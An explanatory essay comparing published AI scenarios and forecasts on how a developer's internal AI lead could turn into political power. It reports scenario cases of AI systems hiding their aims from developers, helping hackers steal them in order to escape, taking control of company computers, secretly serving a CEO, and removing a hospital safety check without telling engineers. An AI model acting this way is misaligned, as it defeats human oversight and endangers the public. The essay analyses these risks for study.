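# How published AI scenarios depict a developer turning an internal lead into power

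## The scenarios compared and the terms they share

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their newest models themselves before they sell them, so for weeks or months the best system in the world may be available only to its maker's staff. Since 2017, several writers have asked what would happen if that lead became very large. They imagine a company whose internal AI does the work of thousands of excellent researchers while the public still has something much weaker, and they follow the consequences until a person or an AI runs a country or the whole world.

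Most of the publications compared here use a scenario, which means a dated, concrete story of one possible future. An ordinary forecast attaches a probability to a single claim, while a scenario lays out a whole sequence of events, such as a company doing something in March, the president hearing of it in May, and somebody leaking a memo in October. At least one step will almost certainly turn out wrong, and the writers know it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best known of these scenarios, calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. The team tried anyway, much as the US military games out a war over Taiwan. Writing down every step raised questions they had not considered, and a concrete public prediction lets everyone check years later who was right.

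Scenarios also suit unreleased AI because outsiders have little else to go on. Hardly anyone outside a company can test a model that stays on its servers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own systems. An invented company and timetable are a poor substitute for facts, and how far to trust a scenario depends on its assumptions, but writing one does make the writer name the point at which an outsider could have noticed something.

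### Six texts, 2017 to 2026

The oldest scenario is a fable, "The Tale of the Omega Team", which opens the book *Life 3.0* by Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT. In it, a secretive group inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and takes over the world through business and the media. Tegmark gives no calendar dates or probabilities, and ends by asking readers whether something like this could happen and whether they would want it to.

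Seven years later, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued for a forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published that June. By extending trends in computing power and algorithms, he concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any cognitive work a person can, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He expects far stronger systems soon afterwards and some form of US government project to run them by 2027 or 2028. He meant the series as a warning. "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI," he wrote when he announced it. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial stake in the future he forecast.

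The nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and splits in October 2027 into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team's stated goal was predictive accuracy, and they recommend neither ending. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median guesses fell somewhat later, and Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* presents the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

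In the same month, on 15 April 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a threat analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy, and it proposes safeguards. It uses short illustrative cases instead of a single plot, and its argument depends on who controls the AI and whom the AI obeys.

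Neither ending of *AI 2027* leaves one person in charge. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a variant that covers this case. Kastner keeps OpenBrain and its timetable, but in August 2027 the CEO gives the company's AIs a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve him. The team's guesses for the chance that a CEO becomes dictator this way, if AI does not take over first, range from 2% to 20%.

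The latest text is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) first reported on 9 July 2026. An *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on a discussion forum lists its six authors as Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, they call the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay the strongest AI from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed a little of the writing, describes it as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

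The six texts come from overlapping groups of people. Three are from the AI Futures Project, Kastner draws heavily on the Forethought analysis and thanks all three of its authors, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both used to work at OpenAI. Where the texts agree, for instance that automated AI research is what makes a lead grow, they show what a fairly small circle of people believes, which is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent texts would be.

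### Internal deployment and the internal lead

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect it to become more common because a very capable model may be most valuable to an AI company as a replacement for AI researchers, its scarcest employees. Selling the model also shows competitors what it can do.

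The definition of "deployment" matters when an agreement depends on it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, before deployment. OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to outsiders, so it can keep its new models in-house without breaking the promise, and the British government learns nothing about them. Real laws may be harder to avoid this way. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover in-house use, while a few cover it explicitly.

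Staff may also run an in-house model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer gets. The CEO in Kastner's scenario works out his plot in conversation with a copy of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, which gives him an advantage over his own security team as well as the outside world.

The internal lead is the gap between the best AI a company uses in-house and the best that rivals, the state or the public can use. The lead over each group can change separately. In the OpenBrain story, the company withholds a new model, Agent-2, in January 2027. The public has only an older generation of models, and competitors are some months behind. A few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. In February, Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The lead over China nearly disappears in a morning, while the lead over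 the American public stays the same.

Most of these scenarios measure the lead in months. Once AI does much of the research, a company gets far more done each month, a speed-up that AI 2027 tracks with a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier. Two companies can therefore stay two months apart while the gap between their models grows enormously.

Kokotajlo attributes the gap between internal and external models to the order in which AI companies automate jobs. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better for the world if they automated everyone else's jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the reverse. The plan he and his colleagues published in 2026 therefore calls for policy to limit the lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* rejects much of the plan but specifically praises its proposal to restrict the gap between internal and external models.

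### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are not superintelligent because they are better at only one task. Tegmark's Omega Team take their strategy from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

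Some steps in these texts don't require superintelligence. Davidson and his co-authors analyse systems that surpass top experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Such systems could arrive well before superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, governments pause AI development for years in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and the whole economy changes during the pause. Part of the worry about a company's private lead therefore remains even if superintelligence is not near.

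The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The term is relative, according to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, because a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today.

Domination is also harder to achieve than destruction. An AI or a government that could wreck civilisation, but would be destroyed with it, does not have a decisive strategic advantage. It is less clear whether the United States had one in the first year after it built the atomic bomb. No other country had the weapon, and one can argue that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once. But it had only a few bombs, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss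 of a great deal of territory and much of its army.

The writers apply the idea of a decisive strategic advantage at two scales, between countries and within one. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence gives the United States or China "a decisive economic and military advantage" over the other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start with someone taking over one state, then consider the rest of the world, since a coup in the country with the best AI might also give its leaders control of the world. In Kastner's scenario, China has a weaker superintelligence of its own, and the CEO bargains with Beijing over spheres of influence on Earth and in space. He rules America without a decisive strategic advantage over the world, so a company's lead can be enough to end a democracy even if it falls well short of Bostrom's standard.

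### Why a better model is not yet power

Tegmark tells the first day of his fable almost hour by hour. The Omegas switch Prometheus on at nine on a Friday morning. It redesigns itself repeatedly, and by nightfall they are using version ten, which is far better at AI programming than they had expected. They can do very little that evening that they could not do that morning, because they keep the machine in a locked room with no internet connection for fear that it will escape. So they set it to build small programs for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that pays people small sums for tasks such as transcribing audio. They earn more than two dollars for each dollar they spend on computing, but the supply of tasks runs short, and earning more than about a million dollars a day would attract attention.

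Many companies earn more than a million dollars a day and control nothing beyond their own business. Everything that turns such an income into power lies outside the model. The Omegas open thousands of accounts under invented names in the months before the launch. They also need shell companies, staff, an audience and eventually candidates who win elections. Their news channels take about two years to gain enough trust to start changing people's minds. In the OpenBrain stories, the company needs the government's contracts and legal powers. In the scenarios Davidson and his co-authors describe, the developer often needs the army, and two of their three dangers arise only once important institutions are using the AI.

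The table sets out, for each text, the route from the lead to control.

| Text | Who holds the lead | Main channel to power | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Omega Team (2017) | A secret team inside one company | Money, then media and elections | The company, through a world government it runs |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | US AI companies, then a US government project | Military and economic superiority | The US government, if it stays ahead of China |
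| *AI 2027* (2025) | OpenBrain | Government contracts and AI throughout the state and economy | Race: the AI itself. Slowdown: the Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials |
| Forethought (2025) | Heads of AI companies, heads of state or military officials | AI that obeys a few people, or that only they can use | Whoever leads the coup |
| Kastner's CEO scenario (2025) | OpenBrain, and within it the CEO | Secretly loyal AI | The CEO, behind a figurehead president |
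| *AI 2040* (2026) | Nobody for long: companies in several countries keep level | A US–China deal that each side can verify | Governments, with trusted AIs guarding the nuclear weapons |

The company as an institution comes out on top only in Tegmark's fable. In the scenarios from 2024 on, the state takes over the project or takes a share in it, or the company loses out to its own AI or its own chief executive. Even Tegmark did not expect the Omegas to keep what they had won. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of Tegmark's book, Impett notes his insistence that Prometheus would eventually escape their control.

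## How a lead in AI research grows inside one company

In the scenarios written since 2024, a company gets its lead by using its AI for AI research. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. The model is good at many things but especially good at helping the company's own researchers. They work faster, so the next model arrives sooner and helps them more than Agent-1 did.

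A new model widens the company's lead only while the company keeps it to itself, since researchers at rival companies could also use a model on public sale. OpenBrain calls Agent-2 too dangerous to release, but it mainly wants the model for its own research. Thousands of copies spend the early months of 2027 producing training data and looking for better methods, and they help find two. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more than written notes can. In the other, the company lets a model think for a very long time, or runs many copies and keeps the best result, then trains a new model to reach that result with less computation, and repeats the process.

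By March, Agent-3 can do any coding job at the company. It is weaker at research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, so OpenBrain has its new AI coders build exercises that teach it. By June most of the human staff have nothing useful to add. The few who do often propose ideas that the AIs tested three weeks earlier and found unpromising. Agent-4 arrives in September, and a single copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed.

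### The progress multiplier

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up a company's progress on algorithms. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines it by comparing the leading company, using AI wherever it helps, with the same company using no AI newer than 2024 to improve its algorithms. Neither version may add much computing power, or "compute". If the company without the newer AI would need five weeks to match one week of the other's progress, the multiplier is 5.

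"Algorithms" here means everything that turns a given amount of compute into a more capable model. The multiplier also accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so a company whose programmers write code five times as fast has a multiplier well below 5.

The table follows OpenBrain through the scenario. The multipliers are the scenario's own, and the last column comes from the arithmetic below it.

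| Date in the scenario | Best AI in-house | Progress multiplier | Total AI progress, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 13 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 times |

Total progress speeds up by less than the multiplier because better algorithms supply only about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, and AI researchers can't speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations. In a normal year, algorithms and compute each contribute six months' worth of progress. With a multiplier of 10, algorithms contribute 60 months' worth and compute still contributes six. That makes 66 months of progress in twelve, or 5.5 times the normal rate, which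 *AI 2027* rounds to about fivefold. For a multiplier of *m*, total progress is (*m* + 1) / 2 times the normal rate.

### What a two-month gap is worth

Take a rival that trails the leader by two calendar months. If the leader has been working at a multiplier of 3, those two months contain six months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the rival lacks all of it. At a multiplier of 50 they contain 100 months, which is more than eight years. (OpenBrain doesn't quite get there in September 2027, because it spent August at 25. Its last two months are worth 75.)

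In *AI 2027*, DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, almost catches up with OpenBrain in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. By August it is two months behind, with an AI research speed multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25, mainly because China has half as much compute as OpenBrain alone.

Measuring a lead in months of ordinary progress can overstate it, because good ideas run out. *AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers halve the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. AI that made research 100 times faster would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching hard limits. Human researchers would reach the same limits in five to ten years. So a company eight years ahead by this measure may simply have reached those limits, and a rival with equally good AI would reach them about two months later. The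 leader's advantage would then depend on what it could do in those two months.

In Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), automated researchers make about a decade of algorithmic progress in roughly a year, an average multiplier of about 10. OpenBrain is somewhat faster. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one begins, the company makes 107 months of ordinary progress, almost nine years, in the seven months from March to September 2027.

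### Fast researchers still wait for experiments

An obvious objection is that AI research needs chips to run experiments, so a team of very fast programmers would soon finish its code and have to wait for results. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist who criticizes *AI 2027*, is confident that a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway improvement without more hardware, won't work.

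Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that the need to run experiments slows research, but disagree about how much. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast starts this stage with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the job of an AI company's best programmer much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The forecast assumes that this AI cuts the time spent writing code about a hundredfold, while waiting for results and deciding what to try next take about as long as before. The company can also give all its chips to its most important team for a while, because that team no longer leaves them idle while it codes. It can run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they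 spoil a long run. Multiplying the guesses for each saving, with a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, gives a 5.8-fold speedup in AI research, which the forecast lowers to 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the multiplier to 25 once AI also chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher would, an estimate that relies on informal polls. Six AI safety researchers estimated, at the median, that they would work at 0.6 times their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 0.4 for frontier companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 0.22 for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers thinking thirty times faster would therefore make progress about seven times faster, and further guesses about their numbers and talent raise the figure to 26. Multiplying the separate savings, as before, gave 417, which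 they thought too high. In 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies answered a similar question, imagining thirty copies of each colleague working thirty times as fast. Their estimates for overall progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace.

Because those answers are so far apart, the multiplier of 25 is an educated guess, and much depends on it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researcher. They would need 19 more years to reach an AI vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. If AI speeds up research by a factor that rises from 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000, those 118 years shrink to about one. The 80% interval for the last step, without AI help, runs from 2.4 years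 to a million years.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman researcher in August, a vastly superhuman researcher in November and superintelligence in December. The median forecast, which also started from a superhuman coder in March 2027, put superintelligence four months later, in April 2028.

### When the loop starts

Other critics doubt that the loop will start on time, or at all. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) made this case against Aschenbrenner, arguing that language models could not reason, that high-quality public training data might run out by about 2028, and that an AI researcher that fabricated even a small share of its results would build further work on them. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, since AI now does a good deal of the work at the companies that build it. The concern about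 data has held up better, and Lifland still lists data as a reason to make his own forecasts later.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the dates in *AI 2027*. It examines the code and method behind the *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement that predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. The forecast starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a skilled person would take. That "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and faster after that.

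The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, and the one after that about 3.6. These times add up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years, wherever it starts. titotal says a Reddit user demonstrated this best, by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still put the median arrival of the superhuman coder in 2035.

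titotal also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution over roughly that period at 3% to 30%. And he found that a graph the team had shared as its prediction did not come from the model at all. To show how little the data settled, he drew six curves that a determined person could defend. On one of them superhuman coders arrive within a year, and on another they never arrive.

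Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him a $500 bounty for the mistakes he found and agreed that the graph did not represent their model. They kept their main claim. Lifland had already revised the model, and the new version still put the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. They said theirs was "(unfortunately)" the best forecast available and challenged others to do better. Another commentator, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal went too far in places by demanding that every curve closely match past data.

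AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The earlier model had assumed that each gain in software efficiency was no harder than the last. It also had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution between the present and the superhuman coder, close to the part titotal had been examining. Accounting for the compute that experiments need added about another year.

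The loop is also less explosive in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so progress kept accelerating. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. Doublings still speed up in 38% of the simulations.

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work, was 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the new medians.

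AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again brought forward its forecasts for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons were doubling about every four months, and Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

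An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two more ways to forecast the date, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation takes today's speed-up as 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and stops when the speed-up reaches 20. That part grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The other methods gave him a similar date, but he chose the inputs for all of them.

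### Rivals that keep up

A working loop gives no company a large lead if its rivals have one too. OpenBrain's lead depends on rivals having weaker models, less compute and poor access to its ideas. Its ideas are the hardest of these advantages to protect. OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

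In July 2027, the other American companies in the story release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They are only about six months behind, but at OpenBrain's multipliers it makes 28 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, so staying six months behind no longer helps them much. China's problem is mostly compute, and stealing a model makes up for that only briefly.

Real leads have so far been smaller. Kannegieter cited a 2024 remark by OpenAI's then chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. In December 2025 Kokotajlo still expected much the same sequence of events as in *AI 2027*, a year or two slower, but he did not expect any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain. The smaller lead changes the scenario more than the delay does. If three or four companies automate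 their research within a few months of one another, each has to worry about the others, and one company would need something else to happen, such as a merger or a government picking a winner, to pull far ahead of everyone else.

### What the labs measured in 2026

Until 2026, nobody outside the companies could say how fast this loop was running. That changed somewhat that year, mostly because of Anthropic.

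In April, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated the Claude Mythos Preview model made them roughly four times as productive. The AI safety group Redwood Research objected, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that the public could not tell which tasks the estimate covered or what it was compared with. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post quoted an earlier survey in which 16 Anthropic staff estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%.

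Anthropic did not treat fourfold productivity as fourfold progress. Its models were improving 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts, but *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of its tests, attributes the gains to advances by human researchers and reports that early claims of big wins from AI had not held up when investigated. In June, the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. That figure reflects how much of the code-writing AI has taken over, but not how much faster the models improve, for the same reason that the superhuman coder's hundredfold gain becomes only a fivefold one.

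METR's investigation, published in November 2026, came much closer to measuring the multiplier. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main estimate as roughly twice the previous pace of improvement on well-defined tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop.) Faster growth in compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's own explanation in April.

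A doubling of total progress implies a larger speed-up in the research itself. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb. The formula from *AI 2027* gives a rough estimate of the research speed-up. If total progress has doubled and compute still contributes the same amount as before, which was half of normal progress, the research speed multiplier is 3. OpenBrain does not reach that level until January 2027. Crediting AI with only 80% of the extra speed lowers the multiplier to 2.6. This agrees with Mowshowitz, who puts reality several months ahead of the scenario.

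However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. With that figure, the same conversion gives a multiplier of about 1.6, a little behind OpenBrain, whose AI roughly doubles its algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. Many of the tests also had clear right answers, and tasks like that are the easiest to train AI on, so the speed-up on messier research could be smaller.

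METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the strongest versions of the argument that limited compute will hold back AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the best sustained pace before AI helped much. The company wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in its study, and she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR's researchers considered most informative.

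## How long the lead stays hidden, and from whom

When a company has a powerful unreleased model, its researchers use it every day, officials get a briefing on it, and foreign spies steal it. In *AI 2027*, the public is among the last to find out.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from release starting in January 2027, and only a "silo" of about 250 people has full knowledge of the model. Two hundred of them work for the company. Most of these build the models, and only ten are alignment researchers, who try to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The other fifty are officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy departments, the federal cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. *AI 2027* compares OpenBrain's security to that of a tech company with about 3,000 people. If OpenBrain is about that size, more than nine in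 ten of its staff are outside the silo.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the executive branch in February, because the White House is about the only body that could stop the company and might hear about the model anyway. The scenario treats Congress and the courts as too slow, divided and poorly informed to interfere. By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3. Congress doesn't react until October, when it reads about Agent-4 in the *New York Times*.

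America's allies also wait to learn of the lead. OpenBrain's narrow reading of "deployment" keeps Britain's testers out, and the European Union is no better informed, because OpenBrain hasn't launched its best models there. In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence pact (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited use of some isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. In October the allies realise that what they had seen was mostly obsolete.

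Chinese intelligence learns much more than London does. Its spies were inside OpenBrain for years before Agent-2 existed, and they steal the model within weeks. Their last informant keeps passing on research ideas until August, when the US government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the informant. By then Beijing knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

In July, OpenBrain responds to its American rivals' new models by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling the public Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators have had a week to test it. Agent-4 arrives in September, and the public first hears of it a month later, when somebody leaks a memo in which the company's alignment researchers argue that the model may be working against its makers.

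The leak brings subpoenas, a public backlash and tighter government control, but it doesn't give ordinary people much earlier access to the models. In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to it in December, and the public gets it around the middle of 2028. That wait of half a year or more is about as long as the gap between Agent-2 and Agent-3-mini. By the public release, Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers.

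By then, even OpenBrain's leaders know little about what their AIs are doing. The AIs' research moves too fast for staff to follow, and *AI 2027* compares the human employees to OpenBrain's board of directors. Agent-4 hides its aims from all of them, and the alignment researchers' only evidence is some odd test results.

### Secrets that Beijing can get and voters can't

In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with barely any background checks. Staff talked about them at San Francisco parties, and visitors could see in through the office windows. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the labs, put itself at level 0 on its own security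 scale. By his reading, a lab would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lab can protect its algorithmic secrets. Probably only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could explain in an hour. Model weights are harder to protect. A security expert he cites estimated that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project.

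His deadline has passed, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can easily say whether he was right, because the victim of a skilled theft doesn't notice it. A later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), depends on such a theft. In this variant of *AI 2027* with three strong American companies, Chinese hackers copy Agent-4 in October 2027, and Agent-4 covers their tracks so that it can escape. OpenBrain and Washington miss the theft, and a month later American intelligence sees only that China's leading model has improved very quickly.

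Security measures against spies can also hide the lead from Americans. In May 2027, OpenBrain's defence contract requires a clearance for everyone who works on its models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers, the last because they might blow the whistle. One spy keeps their job. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and rigid separation between teams. These might well stop a thief, but they would also make it harder for a worried employee to learn enough to warn anyone.

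The table shows how long each group stays in the dark. It includes Kastner's CEO scenario, which AI Futures published.

| Audience | Situational Awareness | *AI 2027* | Three-company race, AI Futures | CEO scenario, AI Futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | No dates, but leading labs have stopped publishing their advances | January to July 2027 for models beyond Agent-1; September to October for Agent-4 | Until May or June 2027 for strong agents; until 10 October for Agent-4 | Notices the CEO's dominance gradually, after the 2028 election |
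| Rival companies | Hear secrets at parties | About six months behind in July 2027 | About one month behind in early 2027 | Suspicious in 2028, but their tests find nothing |
| US government | Wakes up late, then demands a security crackdown | White House: a few weeks. Congress: until October 2027 | Gets model weights under a mid-2027 law; misses the theft of Agent-4 | Never learns whom the AIs obey |
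| Allies | No dates | Five Eyes: until August 2027. Others: until October | No dates | No dates |
| Chinese intelligence | Has the key breakthroughs by June 2026 | Well informed until August 2027 | Steals Agent-2 in early 2027 and Agent-4 in October | OpenBrain discovers its spies by August 2027 |
| Staff and board | Thousands of staff know the main secrets | Most staff from January 2027; everyone until September about Agent-4's aims | Everyone until late September about Agent-4's aims | Everyone but the CEO, throughout |

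Tegmark's Omegas hide their AI from everyone outside the team throughout their rise to power. Forethought's analysis of coups gives no timeline. The agreement at the centre of *AI 2040* limits the gap between internal and public models, so hiding a lead for long would break it.

### Rivals, revenue and leakers

The three-company race scenario keeps the 2027 timetable, but OpenBrain's rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, start the year only a month behind. In the spring, executives argue about whether to sell their best models. Some want more time to fix flaws and would rather spend the computing power on research. Others reply that the first company to market attracts customers and investors, whose money it needs to keep building data centres. The second group wins, and agents that can automate much of software engineering go on sale by June.

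Customers then discover what the company's testers had missed. A hospital network asks Neuro-2, NeuroMorph's model, to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers read the logs and find that the model had identified the risk and gone ahead without telling the engineers. Congress then passes a law that requires companies to give their frontier models to the Department of Energy for testing. In the original story, Congress passes no such law before the October leak.

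This isn't a clean experiment, because AI Futures also changed how Agent-4 behaves when its developers threaten to shut it down and made the government somewhat more competent. Still, the commercial pressure is believable. Even OpenBrain, with its large lead, earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it can't ignore customers and investors for long.

Competition does less to expose a model that is only weeks old. Agent-4 stays in-house in both versions, and the public learns about it from a leaker. Few people are inside the silo, understand the evidence and would risk their careers. OpenBrain has only ten alignment researchers in the silo, and it has already pushed out some of the employees it considered most likely to talk. It can do without them because 300,000 copies of Agent-4 now do most of the work, which leaves far fewer possible leakers than if the company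 needed thousands of people.

In the AI Futures scenario, the CEO needs a few compliant employees to give him access to databases and chips, so he tells them he is investigating insider threats. His copy of the company's AI does the remaining work. Teams hardly talk to each other because everyone is worried about spies, so no employee knows enough to leak anything.

### Claude Mythos

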